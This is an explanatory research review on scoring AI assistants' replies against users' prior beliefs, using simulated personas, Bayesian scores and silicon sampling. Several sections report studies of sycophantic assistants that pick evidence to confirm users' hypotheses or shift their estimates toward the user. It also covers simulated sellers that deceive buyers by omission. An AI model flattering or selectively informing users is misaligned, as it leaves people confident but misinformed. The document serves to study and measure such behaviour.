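# Simulated users as stand-ins for human prior beliefs when scoring AI assistants' replies

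## Why does scoring a reply require knowing what the user already believed?

Researchers score AI assistants' replies to compare models and train better ones. Many scores measure qualities of the text, such as accuracy, completeness or tone. Others measure how far a reply changed what the reader believed and whether the change brought them closer to the truth, which requires knowing what the reader believed beforehand. Collecting these prior beliefs from people takes time and money, so some researchers have a language model play the user and state the prior beliefs instead.

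Suppose an assistant writes that antibiotics do nothing for a common cold, because viruses cause colds and antibiotics act on bacteria. A nurse who reads this raises her estimate that the claim is true from 98% to 99%. Her neighbour, who asks his doctor for antibiotics every winter, raises his from 20% to 85%. The reply informed the neighbour but only confirmed what the nurse already believed. Both read the same words, so a scorer can't distinguish the two cases by reading the reply alone. The user's question sometimes gives a hint, since someone who asks which antibiotic works fastest on a cold probably thinks that one of them works. But the hint doesn't show how strongly they believe it, and many questions contain no hint at all.

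The *prior* is what a person believed, and how strongly, before reading the reply, and the *posterior* is what they believe after it. The neighbour's prior is 20% and his posterior is 85%. A *simulated user* is a language model that stands in for a person and answers as they would. A *persona* is the description of that person given to the model, which may include their age, party, education or past answers. A *judge model* is a language model that grades replies. If it sees only the text about antibiotics, it has to give that text the same grade for both readers.

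*Sycophancy* is an assistant's tendency to agree with the user beyond what the evidence supports, but researchers use the word more loosely. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 70 papers and surveyed 106 experts, of whom 94.3% considered sycophancy a significant problem, though they disagreed about which behaviours qualify. In two benchmarks the paper compares, Google's Gemini ranked as the most sycophantic on a test of giving in to factual rebuttals and the least sycophantic on a test of validation in personal advice. Of the 70 papers, 44 cover openly giving in on a checkable fact, while only 16 cover a subtler form, in which the assistant favours the user's opinion through framing, omission or its choice of evidence. The subtler form is harder to detect from the text because every sentence in such a reply can be true.

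### Confidence without progress

In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) analyze how selective evidence affects a reader who reasons perfectly. She follows Bayes' rule, raising or lowering the probability she gives each hypothesis according to how well it predicted the new evidence. After seeing some initial data $d_0$, she picks a hypothesis $h^*$, with a chance equal to her belief in it, and tells the assistant. An impartial assistant ignores $h^*$ and draws its next example from the world as it is, so over many examples her belief settles on whichever hypothesis best predicts the world. A sycophantic assistant draws examples from the world as it would be if $h^*$ were true, but the reader does not know this and updates as usual.

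Let $\pi(h)$ be her belief in hypothesis $h$ after the initial data, and let $m(x)$ be the chance she gives to seeing example $x$ next, which is $\pi(h)\,p(x|h)$ added up over all the hypotheses. Because she names each hypothesis with a chance equal to her belief in it, $m(x)$ is also how often the sycophantic assistant will in fact produce $x$. Bayes' rule moves her belief to $\pi(h)\,p(x|h)/m(x)$, and the average of that over all the examples she might receive is

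$$\int \frac{\pi(h)\,p(x|h)}{m(x)}\; m(x)\; \mathrm{d}x \;=\; \pi(h).$$

The two $m(x)$ terms cancel, and the prior comes back unchanged.

Some made-up numbers show how an average over users can hide changes in their beliefs. Suppose everyone in a crowd gives hypothesis A a 60% chance and hypothesis B a 40% chance, and so 60% of them name A to the assistant and 40% name B. A certain kind of example turns up 90% of the time if A is true and 30% of the time if B is true. A sycophantic assistant draws its example as if the hypothesis the user named were true. After one example, the people who named A give A a 75% chance on average, and the people who named B give A a 37% chance. The average over the crowd is still 60%, so the crowd as a whole has learned nothing, even though each group has become more confident in the hypothesis it named. This can happen without vanity or wishful thinking, as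 long as users mistakenly assume that the assistant sampled fairly. Kartik Chandra and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a separate formal model. The trade site PPC Land reported that their ideal reasoners came to hold confident false beliefs, and that neither factual guardrails nor warnings to users eliminated the problem.

Batista and Griffiths then tested the idea on 557 people, using a variant of a rule-discovery game that the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1960. Participants saw the sequence 2-4-6 and had to guess the rule behind it, which was that all three numbers must be even. In each of three rounds, they stated a hypothesis and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be right. Between rounds, a chatbot built on GPT-5.1 gave them another sequence, and the researchers varied how the chatbot chose it.

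| Sequences the participant received | Found the rule | Mean change in confidence, first to third round |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| Chosen to break the participant's hypothesis | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| Chosen to fit the participant's hypothesis | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| Left to GPT-5.1's default behaviour | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

A fifth chatbot was instructed to validate participants enthusiastically, and 11.8% of its users discovered the rule. Grading these chatbots by how sure they left people would have ranked the one that gave random sequences last, although its users made the most discoveries by far. Fact-checking would also have missed the problem, since a sequence such as 8-10-12 does fit the rule. Detecting the harm requires knowing each participant's prior, which here is the hypothesis and rating they gave in the first round.

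The confidence results are stronger than the discovery results. Confidence differed greatly between sequences that fitted the hypothesis and sequences that broke it, but the difference in discovery (8.4% against 14.1%) was not statistically significant. The claim about discovery therefore depends on the random sequences. Batista and Griffiths also conclude that default GPT-5.1 was equivalent to the deliberately confirming chatbot, but their margin for equivalence in discovery was 11.9 percentage points, which is larger than either chatbot's discovery rate. Dropout was also uneven, since 16.1% of the people who saw random sequences gave no final rating, against 1.8% in the confirming condition. Batista and Griffiths acknowledge that a number puzzle has low stakes, so the study doesn't show whether the results hold for political or social beliefs.

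### Choices that moved the other way

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, cite that experiment as one reason for concern about sycophantic AI, but write that their own evidence "should assuage such worries". Their 1,510 participants each faced ten of 30 decision tasks, such as dividing money with a stranger, investing in a fund and forecasting a company's earnings. Participants first clicked which of two ways they were leaning. They were then randomly assigned to decide without a chat, after talking to a standard assistant, or after talking to one instructed to help them feel confident in their leaning.

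The standard assistant was sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise a consideration when that consideration favoured the user's side, and 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning. Yet Conlon and Schwardmann found that chatting with it moved choices away from users' leanings, narrowing the gap between the average choices of people with opposite leanings by 0.22 standard deviations compared with no chat. Of the 249 experts the researchers had asked for predictions, 82.3% expected the gap to widen. The more sycophantic assistant, with 77% of its considerations supporting the user's leaning, removed most of the narrowing but did not push people further apart than no chat. On tasks with a correct answer, the standard chat reduced errors by 0.12 standard deviations, which fits the researchers' explanation that useful information outweighed the flattery.

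The two studies disagree less than they seem to. Batista and Griffiths measured people's confidence in a stated hypothesis, and whether the hypothesis was right, in a game where everyone used the chatbot and it supplied all the new evidence. Conlon and Schwardmann compared people's choices with those of a no-chat group, using problems where an assistant could point out things that people had overlooked. In both experiments, evidence selected to suit the user kept people closer to where they had started. The newer study also found that an ordinary assistant tells people things they did not know, and that this had the larger effect across a broad set of decisions.

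For scoring a single reply, though, a leaning says little about the user's prior belief. One click cannot distinguish a person who is 51% sure from a person who is 99% sure, so the design shows that groups moved but not how far anyone's belief did. A measure closer to belief, participants' confidence that the best decision lay on the side of their first leaning, fell by 0.05 standard deviations, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Conlon and Schwardmann add that sycophancy may do more harm where identity or ego is at stake. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied such a setting with 2,405 participants. People who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic assistant were less willing to repair it than people who talked to an assistant built to resist sycophancy. The study did not compare either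 group with people who had no assistant.

### The assistant's shift and the reader's shift

In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, the assistant's words moved towards the user's position, while the user's choice moved away from where it started. People often conflate these two shifts when they discuss sycophancy, but they require different measures.

*BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) measures how far an assistant's probability estimate moves when the user states a belief. It asks a model for the probability of some outcome, such as how a negotiation will end, in three wordings. The first gives only the evidence, the second adds that a named person believes the outcome will happen, and the third replaces the name with "I". Anyone's opinion might reasonably count as a little evidence, so the score is the extra movement when the opinion belongs to the user instead of a third party.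 This is measured as a change in log odds, the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$. A model that gave 70% after the named person's opinion and 80% after the user's would score 0.54 in natural logarithms. When models gave a single direct estimate, scores ran from 0.07 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 1.16 for the smallest Llama model in the test.

No human reader takes part in this procedure. The user exists only as a pronoun in the prompt, and by "prior" Atwell and colleagues mean the model's own probability before it is given the evidence. BASIL can therefore show that an assistant shifts towards its users' views, even on moral questions with no agreed answer, but not whether anyone learned anything.

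Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, measured both how often assistants agreed with users and whether they changed users' opinions. They tested four versions of GPT-5.4-mini with different instructions. On one benchmark of stated views, the version instructed to put accuracy first agreed with the user 54.8% of the time, the unmodified version 71.7% and the most sycophantic one 89.5%. Two hundred people then each discussed three policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of the versions, and reported their opinion and confidence before and after. How often they changed their opinion did not differ significantly between versions. With roughly fifty people per version, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference, so this is weak evidence that the versions had equal effects. It is still a reason not to infer persuasion from an agreement score.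 People who had talked to the accuracy-first version were more likely to lose confidence than people who had talked to the unmodified one, a difference that would not have shown up if the study had recorded only opinions.

*How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) provides terms for describing how a reader's belief changes. In the study, 304 people marked their belief on a slider from 0% to 100%, read an AI reply, and marked their belief again. A *switch* means the person crossed to the other side of the question, and a *shift* is the distance they moved towards or away from the AI's position. In the paper's classification, the neighbour's change about antibiotics is a flip and the nurse's is a reinforcement. Detailed replies in a moderately confident tone changed beliefs most, while very confident replies changed how strongly people held their views but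 reversed fewer stances. A surprising number of people moved away from the AI's position, often because they had misread it. So even someone who knows the reply and the prior belief in full still has to observe or estimate the posterior belief.

### Three sources of a prior

The most direct way to learn what a user believed is to ask them. This costs little when the task is short: Batista and Griffiths paid each participant $1.10 for a median of 5.4 minutes, or about $600 for the whole sample. Longer studies cost more, and Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment took the median participant an hour. The larger expense is recruiting new people for each assistant. Someone who has read one reply no longer holds their original prior, so a fair test of ten assistants on the same question needs ten separate groups of readers. Old chat logs are even harder to use, because nobody can go back and ask those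 users what they believed beforehand.

Asking people what they believe can also change their belief. A question about antibiotics gets people thinking about antibiotics before the assistant replies. Participants in *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), a study of belief change in manipulative chats, answered distractor questions at the outset to limit such priming. The response scale also affects the answers. Wu and colleagues' slider did not allow 50%, so people with no view had to record one.

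Survey data are an easier source of priors where a suitable survey exists. If a poll shows that 40% of people in some age group think antibiotics cure colds, an evaluator can start from that figure without recruiting anyone. But surveys cover a limited number of questions, their wording rarely matches the claim in a given reply, and their answers go out of date. The share of a group that holds a belief also doesn't show how strongly each member holds it. A 40% share could come from a population in which everyone is 40% sure, or from one in which four people in ten are certain and six reject the idea outright, and the same reply would affect beliefs very differently in the two populations.

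Simulation can estimate beliefs that no survey has asked about. An evaluator gives a language model a persona and has it state what that person would believe, or does this with many personas to imitate a poll, which is called silicon sampling. Each new prior takes a few model calls, and the evaluator can reset the simulated user to the same beliefs before testing each assistant. In *KnowSim*, Lee, Jin and colleagues (2026) simulate users who begin a conversation as novices, intermediates or experts, so a patient and a doctor can ask the same question about lymphoma and get different value from the same answer. They checked the simulator against 705 conversations with real people, whom they paid $20 an hour. When people's results differed appreciably between two assistants or teaching styles, the simulator picked the same winner 73–74% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

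The weakness of a simulated prior is that no real person held it, and its errors may also consistently favour one direction. *KnowledgeGain* (2026), a study of how much readers learn from science news, points out that a model told to answer like an average student may still infer the right answer from the wording of the question, and so be more accurate and more certain than human readers. A simulated neighbour with that fault would begin almost as sure about antibiotics as the nurse, so the reply would seem to have taught him almost nothing.

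## How is a reply scored against a simulated prior?

An evaluator asks a simulated user what they believe, shows them the reply, asks again, and computes an *informativeness score* from the two answers. The method combines techniques that researchers developed for other tasks, such as grading summaries, detecting deception and rewarding careful reviewers. KnowSim, by Lee and colleagues, has a similar purpose. Its simulated users learn as they talk, and one of its prompts instructs the assistant to cover new material instead of repeating an explanation.

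The procedure has five steps:

1. List the claims that the reply might change the user's mind about, each one either true or false.
2. Give a language model a persona and ask how likely each claim is, from 0% to 100%. The answers are the simulated prior.
3. Show the reply to the simulated user.
4. Ask the same questions again. The new answers are the posterior.
5. Compute the score from the two sets of answers and, for some scores, from the truth.

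### Choosing the claims and eliciting the beliefs

A claim can belong on the list even if the reply never states it. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a seller who truthfully says that a house has many bathrooms. The buyer may wrongly infer that it also has many bedrooms. If the list covers only bathrooms, the seller's reply looks perfectly informative. Similarly, a reply that praises a drug but leaves out its side effects can lose marks only if the list includes a claim about side effects.

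An evaluator can also have a model identify the claims. In *GuessingGame* (2025), which scores questions instead of replies, a language model reads each question and answer, names the concepts they relate to and gives each concept a number between −1 and 1. The program then updates a probability distribution over those concepts. Having a model identify the claims suits open-ended conversations, but a fixed list makes it easier to compare two assistants because both replies are scored on the same claims.

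The simplest way to elicit a belief is to ask for a probability. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) compared that answer with a fuller estimate of the model's belief, inferred from many of its responses. For the best models, the single answer recovered over 90% of the fuller estimate's predictive performance, but for weak models it was a much poorer summary. This supports asking one question, but the result concerns models' own beliefs, so it doesn't show that a model playing the neighbour reports the neighbour's belief. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) used two other formats, a choice between opposing statements and a rating from 0 to 100, and gave the model the same query before and after it read something or did another task.

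To get the posterior, the evaluator can question the simulated user again or have another model predict the change. *The Hidden Puppet Master* used the second method, giving the model a claim, a real person's initial rating and the whole conversation. The model returned a brief explanation and a whole number from 0 to 100. Either kind of posterior may differ from a real reader's. A simulated user may also answer the same question differently on two calls, so running the procedure once with an irrelevant reply helps show how much of the movement is noise.

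### Four ways to compute the score

Let $p$ be the prior probability of a claim and $q$ the posterior. Let $y$ be 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false.

- *Surprisal* is $-\log_2 p$, where $p$ is the prior probability of the claim the reply makes. A claim the user thought 50% likely carries 1 bit, and one they thought 25% likely carries 2 bits.
- *KL divergence*, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the posterior lies from the prior. For one claim it is $q\log_2\frac{q}{p}+(1-q)\log_2\frac{1-q}{1-p}$.
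- *Absolute belief change* is $|q-p|$.
- *Gain in accuracy* is $(p-y)^2-(q-y)^2$. It uses the Brier score, the squared distance between a stated probability and the truth, and is positive when the reader ends closer to the truth.

The nurse and her neighbour from the antibiotics example can serve as simulated users. Both read the true reply that antibiotics do nothing for a cold. Suppose the neighbour also reads another assistant's reply, which falsely claims that one course of antibiotics cancels every vaccination a person has had. He thought this 5% likely before reading it, and 75% likely after its confident explanation.

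| | Nurse, true reply | Neighbour, true reply | Neighbour, false reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior to posterior | 98% to 99% | 20% to 85% | 5% to 75% |
| Surprisal | 0.03 bits | 2.32 bits | 4.32 bits |
| KL divergence | 0.005 bits | 1.41 bits | 2.45 bits |
| Absolute belief change | 1 point | 65 points | 70 points |
| Gain in accuracy | +0.0003 | +0.62 | −0.56 |

All four scores differ between the nurse and the neighbour, so each can distinguish information from mere confirmation. But the first three rank the false reply above the true one. Surprisal depends only on the prior, so it would give the false reply 4.32 bits even if the neighbour rejected it. KL divergence and absolute change take his reaction into account, but they count a shift away from the truth as much as a shift towards it. Adding a sign doesn't necessarily solve this. Wu and colleagues' shift score is positive whenever the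 reader moves towards the AI's position, even if that position is false. Only the gain in accuracy penalizes the false reply about vaccination, and it requires an evaluator who knows that the claim is false.

*Surprise* has a second meaning that is easy to confuse with the first. *Human Perception of Surprise* (2018) describes a version of surprisal computed from the probabilities of the words in a statement. This measure doesn't account for what the reader believed, and odd wording raises it even when the content is familiar. The paper contrasts it with *Bayesian surprise*, the KL divergence between prior and posterior beliefs. *A taxonomy of surprise definitions* (2022) shows that surprisal alone is not enough to calculate Bayesian surprise.

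KL divergence also depends on which distribution comes first. The taxonomy puts the prior first, whereas the table above puts the posterior first. In the taxonomy's order, the neighbour's true reply scores 1.51 bits and the false one 1.63, so the false reply still scores higher, but by 0.12 bits instead of about 1. In the table's order, the divergence is infinite if a simulated user gives a claim a 0% prior and then raises that probability at all.

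*AutoDiscovery* (2025), a system that searches for surprising scientific hypotheses, asks a model $n$ times whether a hypothesis is true, both before and after showing it the results of a test. If $k$ of the first $n$ answers are "true", it represents the prior as $\mathrm{Beta}(1+k,\,1+n-k)$, a distribution over the probabilities the hypothesis might have, which narrows as $n$ grows. Adding 1 to each count keeps the average belief from reaching 0% or 100%, even when all $n$ answers agree.

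However, the divergence between two such curves also grows with the number of answers. Suppose 20% of the answers are "true" before a reply and 85% after it, with a separate set of answers for each curve. The divergence of the second curve from the first is 28 bits with 20 answers per set and 149 bits with 100. Two evaluators can therefore compare these scores only if they drew the same number of answers.

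The squared distance in the gain in accuracy matters too, because the Brier score is a *strictly proper scoring rule*. In the definition given by *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (2024), a rule $R$ is proper if, when outcomes follow the true distribution $p$, no other forecast $\hat p$ has a better expected score:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}[R(p,y)]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}[R(\hat p,y)].$$

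A scoring rule is strictly proper if only the true distribution achieves the maximum expected score. If 70% of a set of claims are true and readers can't tell which, a reader who gives each claim a 70% probability has an average squared error of 0.21, while a reader who is certain of them all has 0.30. With absolute error instead, the first reader's average is 0.42 and the second's is still 0.30, so the score would favour assistants that make people overconfident. The paper used a strictly proper rule to train a model to write long answers, scoring the forecasts that users made after reading them.

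### A language model as the reader of a summary

Scoring a text by its effect on a reader's predictions is older than chat assistants. In 1998, Eduard Hovy and Chin-Yew Lin proposed grading a summary by having three people guess a document letter by letter. One sees the document, one sees the summary, and one sees neither. The fewer guesses the summary's reader needs, the better the summary. Egan, Vasilyev and Bohannon (2022), in *Play the Shannon Game With Language Models*, replaced the human guessers with GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model.

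Their *Information Difference* is $I(D)-I(D|S)$, where $I(D)$ is the total surprisal of document $D$ for the model and $I(D|S)$ is its surprisal after the model has read summary $S$. The *Shannon Score* divides this by the help that the document itself would give:

$$s(D,S)=\frac{I(D)-I(D|S)}{I(D)-I(D|D)}.$$

In one example, a news story about a whale's record migration had a surprisal of 580. A good one-sentence summary lowered it to 482, and reading the story itself lowered it to 52, a drop of 528. The summary therefore has an Information Difference of 98 and a Shannon Score of 98/528, or 0.19. A nonsensical summary made largely from the story's own words contained nothing true, but it still lowered the surprisal to 540, for a score of 0.08, because those words made the story easier to predict.

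Egan and colleagues compared their scores with expert ratings of 17 summarization systems. Information Difference had the highest rank correlation (0.66) with the experts' relevance ratings of any automatic measure tested, though 17 systems is a small sample. Both scores also rose with summary length.

The simulated reader in this method is GPT-2 with no persona. Its prior is whatever it learned in training, so a fact it learned there adds little to the score, even if most people have never heard it. Simulating the neighbour instead would require giving the model his beliefs before any other text.

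### Deceptive regret and belief misalignment

Abdulhai and colleagues tracked the beliefs of a particular listener. In their simulations, one language model plays a speaker, such as someone selling a house, and another plays the listener, such as a buyer. The scenario fixes the facts, for example whether the house has a garage, a basement or a quiet neighbourhood. In the formal version, the listener is a naive buyer who assumes that anything the seller states is true with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and updates by Bayes' rule. If $\varepsilon$ is 10% and the buyer gave the garage a 20% chance, hearing the seller say there is one raises this to 69%.

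To measure beliefs, the researchers had a language model read the conversation and guess what the listener thought. In the worked examples, each guess is a 1 for "true" or a 0 for "false". The researchers describe a separate model for this job in their main text, but in the appendix they prompt the judge model, which also receives the true facts. This setup can hide the judge's mistakes.

Let $b^t$ be the list of the listener's beliefs after the speaker's $t$-th message, $\phi$ the list of true facts and $n$ the number of messages. The sign $\|\cdot\|_1$ means adding up the absolute differences, which for lists of ones and zeros counts the entries that differ. The two scores are

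$$\text{deceptive regret}=\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^{n}\|b^t-b^{t-1}\|_1,$$

$$\text{belief misalignment}=\frac1n\Big(\|\phi-b^n\|_1-\|\phi-b^0\|_1\Big).$$

Regret is absolute belief change added up over several claims and messages. Misalignment resembles the gain in accuracy with its sign reversed, so a negative number means the listener ended closer to the truth. Misalignment uses plain distance, which makes no difference when beliefs are ones and zeros, but applying it to percentages would again reward overconfidence.

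In one worked example, a buyer starts with wrong beliefs about two of five features and, after talking to a truthful seller, ends with all five right. Misalignment is −0.67, as it should be for an honest seller. Regret usually falls between 0 and 2.5 for this task, and here it is high, at 2, because the buyer's beliefs changed six times. Only two of those changes were lasting corrections. The other four came from the simulated buyer dropping two correct beliefs and later regaining them. It stopped believing there was a backyard before the seller had mentioned one, and stopped believing the neighbourhood was quiet after the seller had said it was. These four changes cancel out in misalignment, which depends only on the buyer's beliefs at the start and end, but they triple the regret.

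In another example, a charity worker says nothing false but leaves out the charity's weaknesses. The count of deceptive statements is zero, while misalignment is 0.25. Abdulhai and colleagues explain that the worker led the donor to believe the charity had already helped 100 children. But the simulated donor held that false belief from the start, so it can't have raised the score. Misalignment rose because the donor became wrong about two other features. One was a planned community kitchen in Kenya, which the donor stopped believing in even though the worker had described it accurately. A score based on change doesn't count a false belief that the reply leaves untouched. To penalize that kind of omission, an evaluator has to compare the reply with a fuller one that would have corrected the mistake.

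To test the scores, 20 people rated 60 of the simulated conversations for deception on a scale from 1 to 5. Belief misalignment correlated with their ratings at 0.788 and deceptive regret at 0.738. Three scores that grade the speaker's statements without tracking beliefs had correlations between 0.584 and 0.672. These results support measuring the effect on a listener instead of grading statements. The evidence for preferring misalignment to regret is weaker, because if the 60 conversations are independent, the 95% confidence interval around 0.788 runs from about 0.67 to 0.87, which includes 0.738. The raters judged how deceptive the speaker seemed, but nobody measured what a human listener would have believed after the same conversation.

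The published averages are harder to interpret than the worked examples. Raw misalignment for the house task usually runs from −1 to 0.5, and Abdulhai and colleagues rescale it to between 0 and 1 before reporting an average of 0.419. If the rescaling is linear, a conversation that leaves accuracy unchanged scores 0.67. An average of 0.419 would then mean that buyers, on average, ended closer to the truth than they began, even though the researchers interpret such averages as considerable deception. An informativeness score should keep its zero point, which separates readers who learned something from those who were misled.

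### Scoring when nobody knows the truth

Measuring belief misalignment requires a list of facts, but much of what assistants write, such as feedback on an essay, has no agreed answer to check against. One alternative is to test how well the reply predicts what another person independently wrote about the same thing.

The idea comes from *peer prediction*, a way of paying people for honest opinions that nobody can verify. Each person earns more when their report helps to predict someone else's. To calculate the payment, the organizer must know in advance how people's reports tend to be related, but for written reviews these relationships are too complicated to specify. *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to estimate the probability of one text given another. The "prior" here is an expectation about texts rather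 than a user's belief about the world.

Xu, Schoenebeck and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard*, turned the payment rule into a score called GEM. For a candidate text $x$ and a reference text $y$ by someone else, it is

$$\log \Pr(y\mid x)-\log\Pr(y),$$

the amount by which reading $x$ makes $y$ more predictable. Averaged over many pairs, this estimates their *mutual information*, which is how much one text reveals about the other. Another model first rewrites both texts in a uniform style, so that a shared way of writing doesn't count as shared content.

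A variant, GEM-S, comes closer to scoring against a prior. It adds a synopsis $z$, such as the abstract of the paper under review, to both terms:

$$\log \Pr(y\mid x,z)-\log\Pr(y\mid z).$$

A review that only repeats the abstract now scores about zero, because the abstract already made that content predictable. The choice of $z$ can change the ranking. When Xu and colleagues scored reviews of machine learning papers, several large models beat the human reviewers both on plain GEM and when $z$ was the abstract. When $z$ also included the strengths and weaknesses that the papers' authors had stated, the human reviewers came first. An evaluator of assistants could use the user's existing beliefs as $z$, so that a reply about antibiotics would score low for the nurse and higher for her neighbour.

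GEM-S scores had a rank correlation of 0.479 with an instructor's grades for students' reviews, compared with 0.537 for scores from GPT-4o acting as a judge. But when the researchers replaced real reviews with ones a model had invented from the abstract alone, GPT-4o's scores rose by 0.72 standard deviations and the GEM-S scores fell by 0.57.

A reply can have high mutual information with the reference text and still be inaccurate. If the text contains a popular myth, a reply that repeats the myth will help to predict the text. The references also have to come from people. Xu and colleagues warn that if every reference review came from GPT-4o, GPT-4o could unfairly receive the top score.

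*Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), by the same group, treats GEM as one member of a family of scores and derives a new member that works claim by claim. The new score splits the reference into single statements and uses a model to judge whether the candidate text supports each one. It then repeats this with a reference from an unrelated task and subtracts the result, so vague remarks that would fit any task add nothing to the score. This matters for training because a model trained to maximize a score will learn whatever inflates it.

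In 30 tests with manipulated texts, such as reworded or padded ones, no manipulation significantly raised the new claim-by-claim score. GEM failed seven tests, and four judge models each failed between 18 and 26. The best judge on each of four datasets agreed more closely with human ratings, with correlations from 0.32 to 0.63, compared with 0.20 to 0.47 for the claim-by-claim score. An evaluator who only wants to rank existing replies might therefore prefer a judge, while one who plans to train on the score has more reason to choose the claim-by-claim method.

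The method in Robertson (2026), *Mutual Evaluation and Supervision without Peers*, does not need a second person's text. The evaluator reruns the same system and counts how many runs it takes to match its first answer, both on the same task and on other tasks. If matches come quickly on the same task and slowly on others, the answers carry information about the task. Robertson proves that, for idealized systems, a payment calculated from these counts equals on average the mutual information between task and answer. This payment also does not measure accuracy. A system would earn the highest possible score if it gave a different wrong answer to every question and repeated that answer whenever it was asked the same question.

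### A poll percentage is not a person's belief

The formulas use a *credence*, one person's degree of belief, but a poll, real or simulated, gives only the share of people who agree. If 52% of a group agree that antibiotics do nothing for a cold, an evaluator who sets $p$ to 52% for everyone in the group is using that share as each person's credence.

Treating the share of a group who agree with a claim as each member's credence requires two assumptions. The first is that the share equals the group's average credence. That would hold if each person's chance of agreeing matched their credence, so that someone who is 70% sure said "agree" seven times in ten. If people instead agree whenever they are more than 50% sure, a 52% share is compatible with any average credence between about 26% and 76%. The second assumption is that everyone in the group holds that average credence.

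The second assumption can distort the score even when the first is true. For example, everyone in one group might be 52% sure, while in another group 52% of people are 95% sure and 48% are 5% sure. The average credence is 52% in both groups. Everyone then reads a reply that multiplies their odds, $p/(1-p)$, by nine.

| Average score | Everyone 52% sure | Divided group |
|---|---|---|
| Surprisal | 0.94 bits | 2.11 bits |
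| KL divergence | 0.51 bits | 0.28 bits |
| Absolute belief change | 39 points | 15 points |
| Gain in accuracy | 0.22 | 0.21 |

Using 52% for each member of the divided group would make the reply seem less surprising than it was and seem to change minds more than twice as much as it did. The gain in accuracy happens to be almost the same either way here, but the average doesn't show that nearly all of it went to the people who had been 5% sure.

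Repeated sampling from a language model creates the same ambiguity. *AutoDiscovery* puts one question to one model many times and treats the share of "true" answers as that model's credence. If an evaluator instead puts the question to 100 different personas, the share is the result of a simulated poll. It is safer to ask each simulated person for a probability, score the reply against each probability, and then average the scores. If the probabilities are averaged first, the reply is scored against a belief that may be one that none of the simulated people holds.

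## How does a language model produce a simulated prior?

To simulate the beliefs of the neighbour who asks for antibiotics every winter, an evaluator might write this prompt:

> You are a 58-year-old man from Ohio. You finished high school and drive a delivery van. Most winters you catch a cold and ask your doctor for antibiotics.
>
> Claim: antibiotics do nothing for a common cold.
>
> How likely do you think it is that this claim is true? Answer as this man would, with a whole number from 0 to 100.

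The persona description can be written without any human data, or it can be based on a few demographic facts or hours of interviews with a real person. The answer can be a single word, a number or a distribution, and the choice of format can affect the prior as much as the persona does.

### Personas made from demographic facts

The simplest prompt leaves out the description of the user, as Egan and colleagues did with their GPT-2 reader. Every user then gets the same prior, including the nurse and her neighbour. An evaluator can also ask the model about a population without describing any individual, for example what share of American adults believe the claim.

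Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022) introduced silicon sampling in *Out of One, Many*, using OpenAI's GPT-3. Given some text, GPT-3 assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. These probabilities depend on the text, so a backstory about a conservative should make conservative answers more likely.

GPT-3 learned from the internet, whose users are not a representative sample of voters. To correct for this, Argyle and colleagues took their backstories from a representative survey. If $B$ is a backstory and $V$ is a vote, the simulated vote share is

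$$P(V)=\sum_B P_{\text{GPT-3}}(V\mid B)\,P_{\text{survey}}(B).$$

The survey supplies the right mix of people, but GPT-3 still has to predict how people with each backstory vote. Argyle and colleagues used the term *algorithmic fidelity* for how closely the relationships between ideas, attitudes and social backgrounds in a model mirror those in human groups. They proposed four criteria:

- People can't tell the model's answers from human ones.
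- Readers can infer the backstory from the answers.
- The answers follow naturally from the backstory.
- The answers relate to each other and to demographics as they do in human data.

They set no numerical threshold for any of these, and asked instead for repeated support from different datasets and groups.

In their first study, they gave GPT-3 a first-person backstory for each of 2,107 survey participants and had it list four words describing Democrats and four describing Republicans. This cost $29. Human judges thought people had written 61.7% of the human lists and 61.2% of GPT-3's. The judges guessed the writer's party correctly for 60.1% of the human lists and 52.8% of GPT-3's, compared with 33% by chance.

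The second study is closer to a simulated prior because it used GPT-3's probabilities. The backstories came from the American National Election Studies, an academic survey of voters, and ended with an unfinished sentence such as "In 2016, I voted for". GPT-3's average probability of a Republican vote was 0.39 in 2012, 0.43 in 2016 and 0.47 in 2020, while the Republican share among the real respondents was 0.40, 0.48 and 0.41. The candidate GPT-3 rated more likely matched the respondent's own vote 85% to 89% of the time. The backstories included party and ideology, which usually predict the vote. Agreement was 97% for strong partisans, but only 53% for independents in 2020. Beliefs about antibiotics are probably more like the independents' votes, since party alone doesn't predict them well.

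A third study gave GPT-3 a person's answers to eleven survey questions and had it predict the twelfth. The strength of association between pairs of answers, on a scale from 0 to 1, differed from the human data by only 0.026 on average, although errors in opposite directions can cancel out in such an average. Argyle and colleagues' evidence supports using silicon samples for groups. They did not claim that a simulated respondent would match the person behind the backstory.

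Their procedure requires each respondent's details, which researchers usually have only after running a survey. *Random Silicon Sampling* (Sun, Lee and colleagues, 2024) needed only the percentage of a group with each trait. Its program used those percentages to invent 5,441 people, drawing race, gender, age, party and four other traits for each, and GPT-3.5 answered once for each person. In ten runs, Joe Biden's simulated share of the 2020 vote was between 56.6% and 58.0%, close to the real respondents' 59%. The match was much looser on ten other questions, on topics such as gender roles and drug addiction. The program also draws each trait separately, so it can invent a strong Republican who is extremely liberal. Such errors may cancel out in a vote share, but they make the method a poor source for any one user's prior.

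### Interviews and digital twins

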